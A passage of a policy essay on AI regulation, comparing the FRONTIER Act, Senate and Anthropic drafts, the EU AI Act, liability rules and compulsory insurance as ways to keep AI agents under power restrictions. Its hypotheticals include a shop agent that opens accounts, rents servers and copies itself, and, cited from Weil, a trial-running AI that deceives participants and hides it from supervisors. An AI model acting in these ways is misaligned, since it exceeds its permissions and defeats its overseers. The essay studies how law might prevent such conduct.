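These laws give all the developers they cover the same duty to have a framework and follow it, but largely let each developer decide what its framework contains. A developer that promises to keep its agents under a spending cap can be penalised for exceeding it, while a rival that made no such promise cannot. The laws may therefore slightly increase the competitive disadvantage of making a strict promise. ARI points out that in the past two years all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that no outside rule stopped them.

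### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want to turn the state approach into federal law. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft's main duties applied to developers with revenue above $500 million and that penalties ran up to $1 million a day. After receiving comments, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on July 23.

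The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers of models above 10^26 operations into three tiers. It counts revenue and spending over the past 36 months, including those of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot escape its tier by splitting itself up.

- Every frontier developer has to publish a report on a new model no later than the day it releases it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
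- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, also needs a public safety framework and an annual independent audit. It has to register, and must send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, also has to hire a government-licensed evaluator, which reports at least every six months on whether its precautions are adequate.

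None of this equalises the timing of releases, because a developer can publish its report and release the model at the same moment. As with a licence, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without registering, but registration requires only a fee and details such as the company's owners and addresses.

The bill does go further than the state laws on substance. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not comply by promising almost nothing. The licensed evaluator would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

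This test might not lead to power restrictions. An unrestricted agent might have expected benefits of $100 billion and expected catastrophic harm of $80 billion, while a spending cap would reduce the benefits to $70 billion and the harm to $10 billion. The capped agent would be better for society, with a net benefit of $60 billion instead of $20 billion, but both versions would pass. A stricter test would be whether a further precaution would prevent more harm than it cost.

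The fines would burden smaller developers far more than larger ones. Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. That maximum is about 22 times the daily revenue of a developer with $50 million in revenue over three years, but about 22% of daily revenue for one with $5 billion and about 2% for one with $50 billion. The largest developers might pay the fine if breaking the rule brought in enough customers, although a court could also order them to comply, and one breach may involve several violations.

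According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, which would probably rule out some improvised interventions like those of June 2026.

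### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September 2026, Senate negotiators considered a different approach. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that their proposal would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court.

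A duty of care is flexible because what counts as reasonable can change with the technology. If most developers adopted spending caps, a court might find it unreasonable to omit them. But until courts or officials settled what the duty required, a cautious developer would do more to comply than a bold one, as with the word "unduly" in the Beijing statement.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported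 that the committee would take no action before the November election.

Cantwell released her own framework in early October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a comprehensive plan for catastrophic risks. In a September statement, she had called for laboratory tests, which would equalise timing only if developers had to wait for the results. The statement did not say what should happen to a model that did badly, or who could stop its release.

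Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked later that month, would make it harder to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to do so. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm from leaving the model on the market. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and the developer challenge it afterwards, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would presumably stay on sale while the court decided.

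The draft requires outside evaluation, but evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would need a new Act of Congress. Hashim still says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. After criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the section on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

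### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers many more models. Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10^23 operations have to provide technical documentation and a copyright policy. If a model was trained with at least 10^25 operations, or the European AI Office designates a smaller one as a systemic risk, its developer also has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. As of May 2026, CSIS counted about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and three above that. Developers often do not publish how many operations they used, so the count relies on outside estimates and may well be too low.

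A voluntary Code of Practice adds detail to the Act. It calls for outside evaluation, but exempts developers whose model is similar to one already considered safe, and developers who cannot find a suitable evaluator. The Act also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine developers who refuse. Developers do not need approval before release, so the Act also leaves release timing unequal.

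Vague reporting duties are also a problem, because developers can interpret them differently, and the one that reports most may look the most dangerous. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is uncertain.

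| Law or proposal | Covered developers | Main duties | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Framework, risk assessment, incident reports | No official has a specific power |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports | No official has a specific power |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Similar, plus an outside audit | No official has a specific power |
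| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Reports for all, audits and licensed evaluators for larger developers | Secretary of Commerce, for up to 90 days at a time |
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty of care | The government, subject to court challenge |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
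| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or by designation | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | European Commission |

These laws and proposals require developers to test for, disclose and reduce risks, but they let developers decide how, and none directly limits what an AI system may acquire. Under all of them, the shop agent could open accounts, rent servers and keep its profits unless its developer decided that this created a catastrophic risk. The American laws generally define that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Only the charter system in S. 5493, which would follow the bill's ban and pause, would come close to a true licence.

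The FRONTIER Act might allow a power restriction in two ways. The Secretary could restrict a dangerous model's access to money or computers instead of suspending it, but only for one developer and only in an emergency. The Under Secretary could also try to include such limits in the minimum requirements for frameworks, which would bind every large developer. Developers would probably challenge this in court, since Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as narrow, so an explicit clause in the statute would be safer.

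### How a weak duty can make a product less safe

A legislature that adopts a power restriction must also decide whether the restriction binds the company that builds the model, the companies that turn it into products, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a modest duty on the downstream company alone can reduce safety.

In the simplest version of the model, a provider builds a general-purpose AI with safety level x. A specialist then adapts it for a particular market and raises its safety to a final level y. The provider's safety work costs x² and the specialist's costs (y − x)², so each extra step costs more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals y. Suppose the companies split it equally.

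Without any rule, each company keeps adding safety until the next small step would cost it as much as its half of the revenue that step adds. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now a law requires the specialist to sell nothing below 0.49, which is slightly less than the market already provides.

1. The provider knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market.
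2. If the provider does no safety work, the specialist has to do it all. This costs 0.49², or 0.2401. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a profit of 0.0049 and stays.
3. The provider now receives 0.245 and spends nothing, which beats its old profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops doing safety work.
4. The final product has a safety level of 0.49, below the 0.5 it had without the law.

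The provider could not do this before the law existed. If it had done nothing then, the specialist would have added only 0.25, and the provider's half of the revenue would have been 0.125.

With an equal split, any duty between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. For example, a duty of 0.38 lowers safety to 0.38. Below 0.375, the provider does better by ignoring the law, so nothing changes. A duty above 0.5 can't make the product less safe than it would be without the law.

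Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak duty backfires. But the provider does not always stop its safety work entirely. In their model, the companies negotiate the split after the government announces the rule. If they choose the split that maximizes their combined profit, a duty of 0.49 raises the provider's share to about 88%. The provider's safety work falls only from 0.25 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls to zero. The product's safety still ends up at 0.49.

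Duties on both companies can have the opposite effect. Suppose the provider must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1. Each then adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, and revenue doubles to 1. If they split the revenue equally, each makes a profit of 0.25 instead of 0.1875, and the product is twice as safe.

They could not have achieved this with a promise. Once the provider had reached 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, earning a profit of 0.3125 and leaving the provider with only 0.125. The law makes the promise credible, so both companies have a reason to want the law.

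A more complex example has one provider and three specialists, and the companies also invest in performance. In this example, a duty on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe, while a duty on the provider alone made all three slightly safer. Duties on both kept that improvement and made the least safe product safer still.

The model has only one provider, so it omits rivals that might attract specialists by offering safer AI models. It also assumes that customers pay for safety, which is doubtful when an AI system endangers strangers. Even so, it suggests a problem with a law that only requires shop owners to supervise their agents. Developers could leave out approval screens and spending controls, and thousands of owners would have to build their own. The clause for the shop agent avoids this by requiring developers to supply the controls and owners to use them.

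### Thresholds, and what they leave out

Every law in the table uses some threshold, because a rule written for a company that spends billions could ruin a small one. The simplest measures are training computation, revenue and spending, but each misses some dangerous developers. A revenue threshold can miss a research company that spends heavily before it earns anything, and a computation or spending threshold can miss the developer of a cheap but very capable model. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might become as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

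The FRONTIER Act handles the research company well, because $1 billion in spending brings a developer into the middle tier with only $50 million in revenue. It handles models that need little computation less well, because the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a model as capable as one that now takes 10^26 operations would need an eighth of that after three years, and the Act would no longer cover it. European officials can designate a smaller model, which avoids this problem but leaves developers somewhat less certain whether the rules will apply to them.

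Exempting small developers may not matter much for disclosure duties, but it does for power restrictions, because an exempt developer can sell a more useful product and take customers from everyone who complies, as in the market-share example. A power restriction should therefore apply to any agent that can spend a business's money, whoever built it. Small developers could get simpler paperwork or free software for the controls, which would reduce their costs without making their products more powerful.

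An exemption for military use is the hardest to refuse. The EU Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Such exemptions become a commercial problem if a developer builds an unrestricted agent for the armed forces and then sells a similar one to civilian customers. A drafter can reduce this problem by exempting the military use but not the model, so that the same agent needs its spending cap as soon as a civilian customer buys it.

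An exemption for internal use would be more serious. A developer that had to restrict every product it sold could still let an unrestricted version run its own research, and so build its next model sooner. Approval before release would not stop this. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to assess internal use, and the Secretary's emergency orders can cover it. But officials would often depend on the developer or its evaluator for information, because customers don't see internal agents.

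Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make every continuing duty harder to enforce. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as a substantial change that requires a new risk assessment. This is sensible because nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and an order suspending the model would have little effect on them. If open weights were entirely exempt, developers could easily avoid a power restriction by publishing the model and leaving customers to connect it to a bank account without controls.

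### Do incumbents benefit?

Critics often object that large companies support regulation because it hurts their smaller rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. In 2025 the US deputy health secretary said the Coalition for Health AI, a private group, risked becoming a "cartel" in which larger organisations would push out startups by making membership a condition of working in the field. The coalition replied that its work was voluntary, according to Faegre Drinker's *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025). This exchange shows that people fear the problem, but not how often it happens.

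Leading AI developers have asked for rules. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023. In June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it proposed putting the main state laws into federal law and then preventing the states from adding their own. A company might propose this to keep out competitors or, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues, to bind its rivals to the same promise, and its public statements would look much the same either way.

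The terms of a rule are more informative than the motives of its supporters. A fixed cost that falls on every developer favours large ones, so a licence with a $2 million audit and no exemptions would deserve suspicion. Thresholds that exempt smaller developers largely resolve this concern. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier has spent at least $1 billion over three years, so three annual audits at $2 million each would add at most 0.6% to its spending. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, likewise says that the bill spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

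Incumbents can still gain in less obvious ways, because they have more influence over what counts as good practice and can afford to wait through a slow approval process that would exhaust a startup's money. Published technical standards and a deadline for the regulator's decision would help new developers with both problems.

### One national statute or many defences

Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework must be "a unifying, preemptive statute", because experience with other digital technologies shows that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. The number of state laws gives his argument some support. Dunne counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law.

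The argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. The three main state laws share most of their terms, and a developer can meet all their deadlines by meeting the shortest. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with European privacy law. If they do, competing developers already face much the same rules. Preemption would then save them some duplicated paperwork but remove little of the competitive penalty.

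A federal law would help more if states began to impose conflicting limits on the power of AI systems. An agent running a single shop with customers in Ohio and Illinois could not easily follow a different spending cap in each state. Congress could set a national cap and bar states from setting different ones, while still letting them pass other safety rules.

In a letter that ARI (2026) published in September, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups asked the Senate for binding, government-written standards that states could still add to. Preemption can also be used to weaken rules, so it matters most that the federal law itself contains a power restriction. If a statute preempted state limits on what agents may acquire but required only disclosure, it would apply equally to every developer but barely restrict any of them.

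Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on controlling models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's similar earlier essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes the drawbacks of extraordinary measures such as restricting what companies can release, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

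Resilience has a competitive advantage in that it does not depend on which developers a law covers. If every bank refused to open an account without confirming that a person had approved it, the check would apply to agents from large developers, agents from small exempt developers, and agents running on downloaded models that somebody had modified at home. Hosting companies could require the same confirmation before renting out servers. No developer would lose business by respecting a limit that its rivals' agents also faced.

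These checks would also need a common rule, since a bank that asked more questions than its competitors might lose customers. But the law already requires banks to identify their customers, so legislators could extend that duty. The checks would do little about an agent that copies itself onto stolen computers, or about a developer's internal use of its own machines. A government still needs to impose duties on developers to address those dangers, and it probably needs the power to stop a model.

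## Imposing it through liability and compulsory insurance

Liability law can restrain a developer without any regulator deciding what its agents may do. The clause for the shop agent forbids copying, however much a customer would pay. Liability would let the developer sell an agent that copies itself, but make the developer pay for any harm that followed. If the expected payments exceed the extra revenue, keeping the restriction is cheaper, and this is true for every developer the same courts can reach.

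Under a negligence standard, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates strict liability with a person who blasts dynamite nearby and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off your hand. Both have to compensate you even if they took reasonable precautions.

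### A price on removing the restriction

To take invented figures, suppose a developer would earn an extra $50 million by removing a power restriction, but removing it adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $100 million in damages, so it would keep the restriction. If removal added only a 1-in-10,000 chance, the expected payment would be $10 million and the developer would remove the restriction, whereas a ban would prevent removal in both cases.

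This works only if the developer expects to pay the whole bill.

| What happens after an accident | Expected payment | Does the developer keep the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays the full $100 billion | $100 million | Yes |
| It has only $20 billion to pay with | $20 million | No |
| It can pay in full, but courts find that it caused the harm in only one case in three | $33 million | No |
| Both problems apply | $7 million | No |

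Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". In this example, liability deters a developer only if it has more than $50 billion to lose. A rival with $20 billion would therefore drop the restriction and take customers from a developer with $300 billion that kept it. Although the same law would apply to both, the poorer developer would compete as if the law did not cover it.

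Negligence should give the same result as strict liability if courts weigh costs against benefits, since a careful developer would spend $50 million to prevent $100 million of harm. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that courts in practice mostly compare a firm with the rest of its industry. If every rival has dropped the restriction, dropping it looks reasonable. Negligence is therefore better at making stragglers adopt a customary precaution than at getting an industry to adopt a new one, although courts can find a whole industry careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did without them.

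Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence may work better than strict liability on developers that are short of money. Suppose the developer with $20 billion faces a 2-in-1,000 chance of the accident with the restriction and a 3-in-1,000 chance without it. Under strict liability, its expected payment is $40 million if it keeps the restriction and $60 million if it does not, so removing the restriction adds only $20 million. Under negligence, its expected payment is zero if it keeps the restriction and $60 million if it does not, which is more than the $50 million it gains by removing the restriction. However, this assumes that a court would hold a careless developer liable for the entire accident without asking whether it would have happened anyway.

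Ramakrishnan's other main objection is that strict liability ignores benefits the developer does not collect. If the unrestricted agent also saved customers $80 million more than they paid for it, removing the restriction would produce $130 million in benefits and $100 million in harm, but strict liability would still prevent it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil replies that governments can subsidise such benefits directly, which is more precise than excusing developers from paying for the risks they create.

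### Power that has not yet hurt anyone

Courts award damages only after somebody has been harmed. The shop agent could open forty accounts, put copies of itself on rented servers and build up a large reserve without harming anyone. A power restriction is meant to prevent this, but nobody can sue until the agent misuses what it has gathered.

Even a person who loses money may have no claim, because negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the developer owes the consumer nothing. He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate civil wrongs) if a person did them. This duty would cover an agent that steals passwords,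 but not one that becomes powerful through ordinary purchases.

Causation is also hard to prove when many agents contribute to the same harm. If agents running on one developer's model buy up the country's candles, the victims know whose model was responsible. If five developers' agents do it together, each developer can argue that the shortage would have happened without its product. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, could not tell whose pills had injured them. The court let them recover damages from the drug's makers according to market share. But each of those injuries came from one company's pills, while the candle shortage would come from the combined purchases of several developers' agents.

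Competition creates a still longer chain of causes. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) describes a developer that publishes information which helps weaker rivals catch up. The leading developers then rush, and one of them releases a harmful system. Weil says it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the first developer liable. For the same reason, a developer that drops a power restriction will not have to pay for the pressure this puts on its rivals to do the same.

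Weil points out that a catastrophe could bankrupt the responsible company or leave the legal system unable to function. Beyond that point, greater harm would not increase the damages the developer expects to pay.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to charge for catastrophic risk when the actual harm is small enough to compensate. Courts would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, if the accident suggested that the same system could easily have caused a catastrophe.

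Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that cannot recruit enough participants honestly. The system deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. In his original paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil also considers diverting part of such awards into an AI safety fund.

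The award must be larger if only some risky deployments lead to such lawsuits. In the worked example, removing the restriction creates $100 million of expected harm. If one such deployment in five leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the award must be $500 million to make the developer's expected payment $100 million. A company with $20 billion could afford that, so its limited wealth would no longer weaken the incentive.

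American law makes such awards difficult. Courts traditionally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil accepts that plaintiffs could rarely prove either. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. The size of the award may be a harder problem. In the clinical trial example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil says some precedents support high multiples.

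Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the awards would make developers much safer even if courts allowed them. It may be hard to identify which small accidents indicate catastrophic risk, juries' estimates would vary widely, and developers might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in precautions. Weil answers that any regulator also has to estimate the risk, and that a jury knows more because it has seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who would rather rely on regulators, but juries would still be inconsistent. If one jury values a risk at $10 million and another values it at $2 billion, competing developers do not face a common price. A legislature could set the amounts in advance for particular acts, such as unauthorised copying, but the awards would then be much like regulatory fines.

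The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones. Weil concedes that a system that hides its intentions until it can do great damage might never cause a small accident, which would leave developers with too little reason to be careful. He also concedes that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents might do little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem. But a power restriction is most needed for agents that gather resources quietly and keep their customers happy, and those agents would give nobody a reason to sue.

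Liability may even discourage developers from looking for problems in their own systems. A developer that tests its agents for unauthorised copying and finds some has created evidence that a future plaintiff could use. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. He concludes that regulators or neutral experts urgently need the power to make developers investigate.

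### When insurers can act as regulators

Compulsory insurance makes developers pay for a risk before any accident, while they still have money. Weil would require more cover as a model's dangerous capabilities increased. A developer could deploy its model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided enough capital to go without insurance, so an insurer's approval would work much like a licence.

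Insurance can also make developers less careful because the insurer pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. In a 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh this problem. Trout has a professional interest in the answer because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though the company did not fund the research.

The paper finds that insurers can do little to reduce ordinary product accidents, because customers already avoid products that hurt them. Insurers can do more to prevent rare disasters that harm outsiders. They try hardest to prevent losses when they have a few very large policies, specialise in one industry, and have no competitors that can copy their safety research. Mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, have done especially well. Strict liability also helps, because under negligence a dominant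 insurer may save money by keeping the industry's standards low.

Trout finds plenty of scope for insurers to improve safety in frontier AI, because developers have several reasons to invest too little in it. They are racing for market share, rivals can copy their safety research, and one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation. Their founders may also be overconfident. Trout was surprised to find that developers' inability to pay for the harm they cause was not the main problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could almost certainly pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Many startups probably could not, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic could depended on whether investors would give them more money after a disaster.

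These figures date from 2025, and Trout cautions that the startups are volatile, so their ability to pay could change quickly. Even a company that can pay $20 billion may be unable to pay for the $100 billion harm in the worked example.

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only if the government designs the requirement carefully. A broad rule that made many companies buy about $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout instead recommends requiring a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks from a financially strong insurer that is not a captive. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer this much, Trout wants the government to encourage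 developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers pool their resources if the developers don't form one.

The worked example suggests that premiums alone would not stop a developer from removing a power restriction. Removing it adds a 1-in-1,000 chance that the insurer pays out the full $2 billion of cover, which should raise the premium by about $2 million. Even if the insurer, unsure of the risk, charged five times that increase, the developer would still gain $40 million by removing the restriction.

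An insurer would therefore have to refuse cover to unrestricted agents, much as cyber insurers require customers to use multi-factor authentication. This condition would amount to a common rule if one insurer covered every frontier developer. But if several insurers competed, one might drop the condition to win business, and the others would loosen theirs in response. A monopoly insurer or a mutual owned by the developers avoids this problem, though the developers could agree to keep a mutual's conditions lax.

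Insurers would also have to assess a risk that nobody has much experience with. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable, including whether losses occur at random and how large a loss could be. Agents that gather power do badly on both tests, because thousands of agents running on the same model could fail together and nobody knows how much damage they could do.

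Insurers have a mixed record of predicting other disasters. They failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion. They did better with nuclear power. A 1981 study cited by Trout calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Nuclear insurers had inspectors and a fairly stable technology to study, whereas an AI developer can change its agents' permissions overnight.

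### The Price-Anderson Act and its cap

American power companies largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes its three layers of cover. Traditional insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Every reactor's operator owes a share of the industry's layer after a serious accident at any plant, rather than paying into a fund beforehand.

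The Act caps what the industry has to pay. Weil objects that this leaves the public to bear the risk of the largest accidents. He thinks the arrangement makes sense only as a way to compensate victims, and that it is a poor fit for AI because nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) similarly warns that state-backed compensation can shift losses to the public while companies keep the profits.

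In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) defends capping developers' liability. Bankruptcy already limits a company's liability, because it can't pay more than it has. If the cap is well above what the company could pay, and the company must insure up to the cap, victims receive more than they would without the scheme. Trout also expects raising a cap far above $200 billion to make developers less active but not more careful.

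Whether the cap is a subsidy therefore depends on how wealthy the developer is. Suppose five AI developers adopted the nuclear scheme, with the same limits and equal shares of the industry's layer. In the worked example, removing the restriction adds $100 million of expected harm, which the scheme would divide as follows.

| Who pays | Share of the $100 billion | Expected cost of removing the restriction |
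|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 million |
| The developer that removed it | $2.6 billion | $2.6 million |
| Its four rivals | $10.4 billion | $10.4 million |
| Taxpayers or uncompensated victims | $86.5 billion | $86.5 million |

Without the scheme, a developer with $300 billion would expect to pay the whole $100 million, so the cap gives it a very large subsidy. A developer with $5 billion would expect to pay only $5 million, and victims of its accidents would do better under the scheme because its rivals and insurers would contribute. Trout's defence therefore works for startups, but for the largest developers the cap would have to be in the hundreds of billions, far more than insurers could cover.

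Sharing the cost also gives each developer less reason to be careful, because its rivals pay most of the industry's bill for any accident it causes. But it gives those rivals a reason to insist that everyone follow the restriction, and the nuclear operators did set up a body to police one another.

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the government has made a modest profit from the scheme. This is weak evidence that there was no subsidy, because no American accident has come close to the cap, and a government that charged too little for the risk could also profit until a large accident happened.

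The government's fees also failed to reward safety. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout explains that they depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more carefully. Trout proposes that AI developers instead pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the risk. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. A developer's own answers could be excluded when its fee is set.

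Such a fee could solve the problem of developers that cannot pay, because it is due before any harm occurs. If the experts estimated the risk correctly, removing the restriction would cost even a developer worth $20 billion an extra $100 million in fees. If they thought the added risk was 1 in 3,000, the extra fee would be only $33 million, and the developer would remove the restriction. Trout also bases the fee on the computation used in training. To protect a power restriction, the survey would have to include separate questions about the same model with and without it.

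### Liability law for AI at the end of 2026

Ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. Product liability, some of which is strict, may also apply, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Even if software is a product, product liability would not cover harm to outsiders from a developer's internal use of a model, or many cases in which a developer releases a model's weights. Courts could treat AI as abnormally dangerous, like dynamite, but one test is whether an activity is uncommon, and AI is becoming more common every year.

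A California law prevents developers from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, so a developer could not defend itself by saying that its agent had opened an account on its own. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

The main lawsuits so far concern chatbots, and several involve suicides. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. If a court accepted this, the case would show that liability can penalise a developer for reducing safety work to release before a competitor. But the family can sue only because the teenager died, and a developer that reduced safety work without hurting anyone would pay nothing.

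The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let people bring product liability claims under federal law when an AI system causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken warranties, or products that are defective and unreasonably dangerous. The bill would also restrict unfair liability waivers. The bill would settle whether AI counts as a product, but nobody could sue under it over an agent that gathered power without injuring anyone. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

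Differences between state liability rules raise legal costs, but they distort competition less than the legal scholar Kevin Frazier suggests. Courts generally apply the law of the place where the injury happened, so developers that sell nationwide face much the same set of rules wherever they are based. Frazier argued that a patchwork of state rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and Weil responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025).

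The European Union is taking a narrower approach than it once planned. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept negligence as the standard but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a developer's fault caused what its system did. In the worked example, this presumption would have protected the restriction if it had raised the chance of proving causation from one in three to more than one in two. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so.

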